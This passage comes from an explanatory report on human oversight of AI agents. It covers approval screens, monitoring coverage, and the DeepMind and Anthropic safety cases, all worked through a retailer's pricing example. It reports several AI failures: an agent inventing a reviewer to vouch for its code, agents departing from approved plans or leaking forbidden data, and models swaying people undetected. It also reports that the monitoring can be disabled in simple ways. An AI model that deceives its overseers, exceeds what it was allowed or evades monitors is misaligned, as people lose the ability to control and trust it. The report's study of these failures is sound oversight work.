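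Other evidence on plan review is less encouraging. Six of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or approving them with little scrutiny. At another company, engineers approved 82 percent of the plans an agent produced. Felder and colleagues then built a tool that displays a plan's assumptions and lets developers challenge them one by one. The 16 developers who tried it reported more control and addressed the software's behaviour more often, but took longer. Their reports of more control are weak evidence that they would have caught more failures.

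Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which agents frequently deviated from their plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that developers have to judge both the code an agent produces and the actions it takes while working, and that we know little about whether people who judge the code carefully are as careful with the actions, or vice versa. The retailer therefore needs a program that compares the actual changes with the approved plan and stops the job if they differ.

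Asking for too few decisions can also be a problem. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested 48 people and found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.5 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. Participants in an earlier part of the research disliked confirming only at the end. For a long job, the retailer could ask for approval twice, once for the plan and once before the changes go live. If plans get longer while review times get shorter, the decisions have become too large.

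### Independent evidence and a second reviewer

A larger decision helps only if the person can see what it involves. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, and nothing in the request shows that the report contains the forbidden rows.

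The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens, each of which showed more information than the last or organised it better. The evidence came from a record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
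| **Short description of the action** | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| **Exact details of the action** | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| **The same, plus the user's instructions and a full log** | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| **The same facts, with the combined effect stated** | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. The benefit of organising them is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two screens could be anything from a 20-point reduction in unsafe approvals to a 4-point increase. Even with the best screen, people approved about one unsafe request in four, and they would probably do worse if unsafe requests were rare. When the problem depended on a chain of steps, the last two screens did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 each.

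The best screen doubled the time per decision and raised the workload score from 27 to 43 out of 100. At the median times, reviewing 400 commands a day would take almost four hours instead of two. The retailer can show reviewers this evidence only if it also gives them fewer decisions to make.

Showing people more detail may not help by itself. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a long display of an agent's steps. Hossain and colleagues note that a different display helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence. Similarly, Green describes studies in which people trusted wrong recommendations more when they came with an explanation.

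A summary such as "this job changes 1,200 Swiss prices" should link to the affected rows. To find out whether reviewers use the link, the retailer can insert a test job whose summary doesn't match its rows. If reviewers approve the job, they are trusting the summary instead of the agent.

A second reviewer adds protection only by catching failures that the first one misses, so the second should decide without seeing the first one's answer. Green reports that asking people for a preliminary judgement before they see an algorithm's suggestion can improve their decisions, and the same precaution makes sense between two people.

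A second reviewer doubles the labour and adds false alarms. If each person wrongly refuses 2 percent of harmless requests and either can stop a job, the pair may stop almost 4 percent of those requests. The retailer should choose the second reviewer itself rather than leave the choice to the AI system, since AISI's agent invented a reviewer to vouch for its code. Two reviewers who agree on everything may both be right, but if they also miss the same seeded failures, the second adds little.

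### When the machine hands control back

After 3 blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code pauses auto mode and shows the user permission prompts again. According to Anthropic, users can't change these thresholds, and auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action.

The person has one advantage over someone who approves routine commands, because the pause is a visible sign that something is wrong. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions, independently of each other, it would block three particular harmless actions in a row about once in 16 million times. Three blocks in a row therefore probably have a common cause. Either the agent keeps trying something it should not do, or the classifier lacks the same fact each time.

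Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the company's systems. If so, most of these pauses are false alarms, and users may learn to approve them as they do other prompts.

The user also returns to the work without having followed it. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once must decide with minimal information. A Claude Code user gets a prompt about one action, but the attempts that led to it are more useful evidence. The user is therefore more likely to look carefully, but may be no better able to tell which explanation is right.

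The retailer could improve this by pausing the whole job and showing the engineer the original request, the blocked actions, the rules they broke and the current state of the database. The engineer would then supply a missing fact, change the task or end it. Hossain and colleagues similarly suggest sending cases their gate cannot decide to a reviewer, with a note of what evidence is missing. The handover isn't working if engineers approve nearly every paused action within seconds, or if the same block returns each week.

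There may be nobody to ask at night. Anthropic originally described ending unattended runs at the threshold, but according to its current documentation, the blocked action does not run and Claude keeps working. The retailer would need its own rule for stopping overnight jobs.

### Skill, practice and workload

Even a reviewer with good evidence and enough time needs to know how to do the work. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation removes the practice its human supervisor needs. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use, and knowledge of the process, which people develop by acting and seeing the results. When the operator has to step in, something has usually gone wrong, so the task requires more skill than normal operation. The most successful systems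 may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice.

Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An engineer could likewise tick "checked" beside every price change without noticing what the prices are.

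Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a feedback loop. If developers use approvals to train an agent, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write plans that are easy to skim. Their proposals include:

- regular practice at the task without AI
- enforced breaks, and shifts that share long jobs among several people
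- rotation between different tasks, or between assisted and unassisted work
- reviewers who do not benefit from approval and have no output targets to meet
- planted errors, with a break, rotation or retraining for reviewers who miss them

Mitchell and colleagues don't test these proposals as a package. Some of their evidence for skill loss comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from developers' own accounts. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions the person has to authorise. This difference explains why the task is harder, but it doesn't show how quickly reviewers lose skill.

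The retailer can check with little effort whether its staff are losing the skill of converting prices by hand. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The World Economic Forum's 2026 opinion piece *The oversight paradox* compares this to pilots who must regularly fly without the autopilot. A member of the retailer's pricing team could convert a small price table by hand every week and compare the result with the agent's. If the manual work becomes slower or less accurate, the skill is fading.

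Practice takes time away from other work, and with rotation each new reviewer has to learn what the agent has been doing. Changing reviewers weekly may therefore work better than changing them every hour. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that tracking review times and refusals is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behavior just to satisfy the measure. For example, an engineer who has to spend 30 seconds on each prompt can leave it open and look elsewhere.

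Bainbridge is also concerned that operators will stop trusting the system if planted failures make them see more faults. The retailer can reduce this risk by telling reviewers afterwards which failures were tests.

### The dispute over routine approval

Given these results, the retailer might stop asking its engineer to approve routine commands. In the earlier example of a million actions, removing an approver with a conditional catch rate of 5.2 percent would let through less than one extra harmful action and free a lot of time. If the rate were 35 percent, about four extra harmful actions would get through.

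Critics of human approval add that it can do harm by making people feel safe. Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these documents describe. He argues that the promise of oversight helps governments adopt flawed systems, and that officials should improve or stop using any algorithm they don't trust without frequent human corrections.

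Asking a person to approve a system's output can also shift blame to them from the people who chose the system. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although the chief also said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators had been careless, but more senior people had chosen the system.

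Much of Green's evidence concerns whether judges wisely override predictions about people, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending. People can often check whether a database command is correct, so they may do better at reviewing one. Green also cites a study in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Defenders of human involvement argue that even if people catch few errors, someone should be answerable for a decision, the people it affects should be able to challenge it, and no rule covers every case. Green accepts much of this, noting that discretion lets officials respond to unforeseen circumstances and that automated decisions can leave people without notice or a chance to object. Green therefore opposes simply abandoning human oversight and leaving the decisions to machines.

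These purposes are separate from risk reduction, and routine approval serves them poorly. The retailer can provide for each one directly:

| Purpose | What the retailer needs | How to tell whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk reduction** | A check that stops harmful actions the other safeguards missed | The conditional catch rate in seeded tests |
| **Accountability** | A named manager who chooses the agent's permissions and can withdraw them | After a failure, the manager can explain the choice and change it |
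| **Contestable decisions** | Notice to affected customers, and someone who can reverse the result | How quickly complaints get an answer, and whether justified ones change the outcome |
| **Novel cases** | A route to a person with relevant knowledge when no rule fits | Whether such cases reach that person in time |

An engineer who clicks "approve" 400 times a day does not make the manager more accountable or help a customer whose order the agent cancelled unfairly. Green points out that later review also has a weakness, because the harm has already happened and many people don't know how to complain. The retailer should therefore notify affected customers without waiting for them to ask.

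Oversight can also continue without routine approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews that found developers overseeing agents in four ways: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that experienced users of Anthropic's agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. Their interruptions may be well chosen, but this pattern doesn't show how many failures the users catch.

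The critics are right about routine commands if the measured catch rate is low and stronger safeguards take over. Their argument is weaker where a person has knowledge the AI system lacks, such as what a coffee machine should cost in Germany. The retailer should keep human approval for those decisions and measure its catch rate.

### The retailer's new process

The original failure began when an engineer asked the agent to convert the Swiss shop's prices from francs to euros, and the agent converted the German prices too. In the new process, the same job runs as follows:

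1. The engineer enters the request and names the Swiss shop as the only one it may change.
2. The agent works with read-only access to live data and writes its proposed prices to a separate table.
3. The database rejects any proposed change outside the Swiss shop. No approval can lift this limit.
4. A pricing specialist who did not make the request writes down roughly how many prices should change and by how much.
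5. The specialist then sees the old and new prices, with their currencies, taken directly from the database. If they don't match the expectation, the job stops.
6. A program publishes 50 of the approved prices first and the rest an hour later. It keeps the old prices for 14 days.

Step 3 stops the original error without anyone having to notice it. If the engineer names the German shop by mistake, that step no longer helps, but the specialist can see that the German prices were already in euros. If the agent uses the wrong exchange rate for the Swiss prices, the specialist's own estimate should reveal the error.

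The engineer no longer approves individual commands. If five of the day's 20 jobs change prices and each takes ten minutes to review, the pricing team spends 50 minutes a day on them. Price changes are slower, and the retailer has to maintain the permissions. It also can't apply the engineer's old catch rate to the specialist, so it has to run new seeded tests before it claims any reduction in risk.

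People at the retailer still decide:

- **The responsible manager:** which jobs the agent may do, with which permissions, and when to withdraw it from service.
- **The pricing specialist:** whether a proposed price change is what the business wants.
- **The marketing manager:** whether to release or cancel a mass email during its hold.
- **The sales manager:** who goes without when there are more orders than heaters.
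- **The engineer on duty:** whether a blocked job needs a missing fact, a different task or an end.
- **The customer service team:** whether a complaint about the agent's decision is justified and how to put it right.

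## Stating the oversight claim in a safety case and deciding what to accept

The retailer now relies on a pricing specialist to catch errors that the filter and the database limits let through. It still has to estimate how many of those errors the specialist will stop, justify that estimate, and find someone with the authority to accept the risk from the rest. Engineers combine these steps in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

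### Claims, arguments and evidence

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and their use has since spread to fields such as car safety, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

A common notation separates claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the specialist stops at least 80 percent of price changes in the wrong currency". The evidence might be the results of 29 seeded tests. The argument gives the reasons those results support the claim, which here would have to include why the planted errors resemble real ones and why a result from last summer still applies. If the retailer attaches the test results to the claim without an argument, readers can't see that the claim depends on these assumptions.

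Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for advanced AI often start too late, when the developer already has a finished model to justify. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely confirms an earlier decision. To avoid this, the retailer should draft the claim before it designs the specialist's screen, because a claim about wrong currencies makes it obvious that the screen has to show currencies.

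### Settling doubts

Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, includes a search for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if true. For example, the specialist might have recognised the planted errors as tests. The retailer can refute a defeater with evidence, change the system to remove the problem, or narrow the claim so that the doubt no longer applies. If it can do none of these, the defeater becomes a residual doubt, and somebody has to assess the risk, tell the decision-maker about it and get it accepted. The aim is a case in which no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

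Small doubts about the parts of an argument can add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a fragment of an argument about cyberattacks. The fragment has seven parts, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. Being 95 percent confident in the conclusion requires about 99.3 percent confidence in each part, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. If confidence in each part is only 95 percent, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 70 percent. This calculation treats the parts as independent, and an argument with several separate lines of support for the same claim could justify more confidence.

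A probability inside a claim is also different from confidence in the claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and has been right 19 times out of 20. For the retailer, the forecast is "the specialist stops at least 80 percent." Test results may support it at 95 percent statistical confidence, but that figure accounts only for random variation in the tests. Overall confidence in the claim must be lower because the tests may have been unrealistic.

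### The oversight premise in DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The fullest outside examination is by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. As they reconstruct it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

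1. People under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm.
2. DeepMind's AI systems will be under oversight at least as strong.
3. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would therefore need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can. It would also need basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
4. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show enough of these abilities.

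The first two steps determine what the tests have to show. If oversight is weaker than DeepMind assumed, a less skilled model could cause severe harm, and the same test results would no longer support the conclusion.

DeepMind labelled its evidence for the first step "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found a short paragraph in the paper asserting that oversight of employees had historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the company. They found no formal threat modelling or worked examples.

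The reviewers also looked for counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more, but the estimate they cite is an upper bound, "up to £2.3bn". On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automated emails about the error before trading began, and that nobody had acted on them. In both cases, people with ordinary access made a change without needing to hide anything, and their employer's controls let it through.

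CrowdStrike is a better counter-example than Knight. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion, and Knight lost less than half of that. Both cases were accidents, while DeepMind's paragraph was about sabotage, but they still count against the premise because an employee who made the same change on purpose would not have needed exceptional stealth. The reviewers also mention Société Générale, which is closer to what DeepMind had in mind. The French bank lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader deliberately concealed unauthorised positions.

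### An undescribed oversight regime

The reviewers could not judge whether DeepMind's oversight would work, because the paper described it only in general terms. The paper did not specify who reviews the model's work, who may approve it, how fast someone can intervene, who a worried reviewer should contact, or how to shut the system down. It described the model as being for "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant within DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

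The reviewers drew their own model of the system, with 11 components. It separates the person who sets the task from the person who reviews the result, and it includes the agent's memory, tools, permissions, monitors and logs. DeepMind's tests had examined only one component, the language model. A language model that fails a stealth test might still do damage unnoticed if its permissions are too broad or its logs are incomplete.

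DeepMind had raised many of the doubts itself. Of the 20 defeaters in the review's list, ten came from DeepMind's own paper, and five of those concern oversight:

- A model might have another superhuman ability, such as writing code that people cannot understand.
- It might act faster than people can respond.
- It might have more opportunities to cause harm than an employee, and so need less stealth.
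- Oversight of AI might be weaker than oversight of people, especially if reviewers receive large volumes of AI-written code.
- Economic pressure might lead the developer to use weaker oversight.

The reviewers added that oversight may deteriorate. If AI systems help write the monitors and logging software that later oversee AI, the overseer depends on the AI systems it is supposed to check. The reviewers also cited one of DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without being detected.

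DeepMind called its defeaters important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The safety case's reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the defeaters as residual risks. DeepMind had neither estimated those risks nor explained why they were acceptable, so the reviewers concluded that nobody could accept them. To turn a doubt such as "reviewers may receive too much code" into a residual risk that somebody can accept, DeepMind would have to say how much code each code reviewer receives, how many harmful changes they miss at that volume and what those changes could do.

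This criticism is fair if DeepMind used the paper to decide on a release, but the reviewers could not establish whether it did. If the paper was research, a careful researcher should list unresolved doubts. The reviewers praise the paper for being unusually explicit and acknowledge that harsh criticism could discourage other companies from publishing.

The review has its own limits. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months, and some had never worked on a safety case before. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft. To offset the developer's bias, they tried to show that the system was unsafe. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-developed the method they applied. The reviewers showed that DeepMind had not justified its premise, but they did not measure anyone's oversight, so their findings leave open whether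 DeepMind's staff would have caught a scheming model.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's published risk assessments also rely on monitoring and human review. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed these assessments three times in 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

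METR recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code from 10 percent coverage to nearly full coverage. A monitor that reads only one session in ten and catches 90 percent of the harmful sessions it reads would catch 9 percent of all harmful sessions, assuming they are spread evenly. Even a perfect human reviewer of its alerts could not raise that figure.

METR also advised Anthropic to attack its own review processes, including monitoring and reviews of proposed code changes, to see what they miss. That would supply the kind of evidence DeepMind's case lacked. For important judgements made by an AI system, METR suggested using several different models and, ideally, having people verify the results. It also raised what it rated a minor concern about independence, because text that triggers misbehaviour in one copy of a model might affect a monitor too.

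METR found human judgement useful as evidence in one case but unconvincing in another. When an automated scan failed on 4 percent of Anthropic's training environments, a basic human review of those environments substantially reduced METR's uncertainty. But METR was unconvinced by a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five initially said that this was likely or already possible, but they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, so the final count was zero. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

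Anthropic's monitoring had grown by the time its *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), a monitor that reads both prompts and answers covered roughly half of the text from Anthropic's agents at some point. A second stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 records a week to human researchers, which is few enough to read carefully. However, the blog also reports that some agent use remains uncovered and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring.

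For METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication, though it requested no redactions. Reviewers who rely solely on a risk report can test its reasoning but not whether the monitors work as described.

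METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to prompt a company to reassess. If the company alone decides whether a model has crossed it, an outdated assessment may stay in force.

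### What the two companies treat as acceptable

DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases acceptance on what a model can do. It defines critical capability levels for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment, and the company releases a model externally only after judging its assessment against those levels acceptable. If a model stays below the alert threshold for one of these levels, DeepMind assumes that the models it develops before the next round of tests will not reach that level. The reviewers note that these categories omit ordinary mistakes and failures that arise when several agents interact. Those are the failures an overseer at a company like the retailer is most likely to face.

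Anthropic's approach is broader, because its report also addresses the risk that remains after its safeguards. The report separates monitoring after the event from measures that can block an action, and treats reversible threats separately from irreversible ones. However, it states its conclusions in words rather than numbers. For example, it says catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If one reader takes this to mean 60 percent and another 80 percent, the first expects twice as much unmitigated harm as the second.

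Neither approach specifies how many failures an overseer may miss. Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers can follow standards that set how much assurance a given level of danger requires. Barrett, Fox and colleagues note that the most advanced AI has no such standard, so each developer decides for itself how much assurance is enough.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law sets a more demanding test, requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call a risk that meets this test "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In the leading case, decided in 1949 after a mine collapse killed a worker, the court held that an employer may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it takes would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The employer has to prove this. Employers must therefore still take a measure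 whose burden is slightly greater than the harm it prevents.

HSE also sets an upper and a lower limit. It regards a risk above the upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and its guideline for that limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for members of the public. Below about 1 in a million per year, it normally asks for no further reduction. Between the two limits, a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

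These rules protect people's health and safety, but the retailer can borrow the reasoning for financial harm. Suppose six wrong price changes reach the specialist every ten years, and each would cost the retailer and its customers €50,000. Without a review, the average loss would be €30,000 a year. The options are:

| Measure | Cost per year | Loss prevented per year | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
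| **Specialist's review**, 50 minutes a day at €40 an hour, stopping 80 percent | €8,300 | €24,000 | 0.3 |
| **Second reviewer**, stopping half of what the specialist misses | €8,300 | €3,000 | 2.8 |
| **Program** that compares prices with supplier invoices, also stopping half | €1,000 | €3,000 | 0.3 |
| **Second reviewer after the program**, stopping half of what is left | €8,300 | €1,500 | 5.5 |

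The specialist's review and the program are clearly worth having. A ratio of 2.8 would be a weak reason to refuse a second reviewer, since the law sets no fixed ratio and favours safety. With the program in place, the ratio rises to 5.5, which makes refusal easier to defend. The retailer therefore has to look for cheaper measures before it can claim that the remaining risk is ALARP.

The test's result depends on its estimates. If the specialist actually stops 20 percent of errors, the second reviewer would prevent €12,000 a year in losses without the program and would easily pay for itself. An overestimated catch rate can therefore make it seem acceptable for a company to stop improving.

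### Who may accept the remaining risk

The person who accepts a risk should be able to reduce it or end it. At the retailer, that is the responsible manager. The specialist can do neither, and an engineer with a deadline has a reason to underestimate the risk. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend naming the organisation, rather than individual employees, as the author of a safety case, because the organisation takes responsibility for the release. This makes criticism less personal, but the retailer still needs to record which manager accepted the risk.

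The objection to this is that companies accept risks that other people bear. Suppose the agent leaks 40,000 customers' addresses. Dealing with the leak costs the retailer €20,000, while fraud costs customers an average of €5 each, or €200,000 in total. If the retailer counts only its own loss, it leaves out ten elevenths of the harm and will reject safeguards that are well worth their cost. The customers gain little from the agent and never agreed to the risk.

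A company can reply that almost every business exposes strangers to some risk and cannot ask each of them for permission. Society handles this by setting legal limits and letting companies act within them. The argument works for fuel depots, where regulators have set such limits. It is weaker for AI, where the EU's AI Act leaves the provider to judge what is acceptable. DeepMind has written that it is for society to decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers reply that until society agrees, the developer has to state what scale of harm its safety case covers.

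Other fields give the people at risk a say in whether the risk is accepted. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires a representative of the system's users to agree formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an external review of the risk report, but according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August edition. The retailer could count customers' losses in full, publish the risk it has accepted and ask a consumer organisation to comment. These steps don't amount to consent, but they make it harder for the retailer to save money at customers' expense without anyone noticing.

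### An unsound claim and a sound one

A typical oversight claim for the retailer might read, "A qualified employee reviews all the agent's price changes, so the risk of wrong prices is acceptably low." This is unsound because it would still look true if the employee approved every job within five seconds. The claim doesn't specify which failures the employee should catch, includes no evidence that they catch them, and has no expiry date.

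A sound claim, with invented test results, could read:

> When the filter and database limits let through a job that would publish prices in the wrong currency or at the wrong exchange rate in the shop it names, the pricing specialist stops it in at least 80 percent of cases before customers see the prices.

The retailer would attach the following terms:

- **Person:** The claim covers only the specialist who took the tests, and only jobs that someone else requested. When the specialist is away, price jobs wait.
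- **Time available:** The specialist has ten minutes per job and receives at most five jobs a day. No price goes live before the decision.
- **Measured catch rate:** The specialist caught 27 of 29 seeded errors, one a week from May to November 2026. That is 93 percent, with a lower limit of about 80 percent at 95 percent confidence. The specialist also refused 14 of 696 sound jobs.
- **Expiry:** The claim ends on 31 May 2027 unless new tests support it.
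- **Withdrawal:** The claim lapses at once if the retailer changes the model, the filter or the specialist's screen, adds a currency, exceeds five jobs a day or stops the weekly tests. It also lapses if a wrong price of this kind reaches customers.
- **Accepted risk:** With six such errors reaching the specialist every ten years and a catch rate of 80 percent, about one gets through every eight years. The responsible manager has accepted this.

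The expiry date and withdrawal events follow advice from Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, who warn that a safety case otherwise weakens unnoticed as the system changes. DeepMind's case covered immediate successors of its model for four months, but named no measurable event that would end it sooner. The retailer's events are all easy to observe, so the manager doesn't have to judge whether the agent has become "significantly more capable".

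The retailer also records the doubts about its claim and how it settled each one:

| Defeater | How the retailer deals with it |
|---|---|
| The specialist may have recognised the seeded errors as tests. | **Refutes it:** the specialist marked any job that looked artificial, and marked no seeded job. |
| The specialist may use the same wrong exchange rate as the agent. | **Changes the system:** the specialist's screen takes the rate directly from the bank. |
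| Weekly tests make errors about 80 times as common as they would otherwise be, which may keep the specialist alert. | **Narrows the claim:** it holds only while the weekly tests continue. |
| A real error may look unlike any of the 29 examples. | **Accepts a residual doubt:** the manager knows that the 80 percent may not apply to such an error, and has set aside €50,000 to compensate customers. |

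One wrong price in eight years is compatible with the claim, but it may also be the first sign that the specialist has stopped looking closely. When the claim lapses for any reason, the agent therefore loses its permission to publish prices, and the pricing team enters them by hand until the manager has new evidence.
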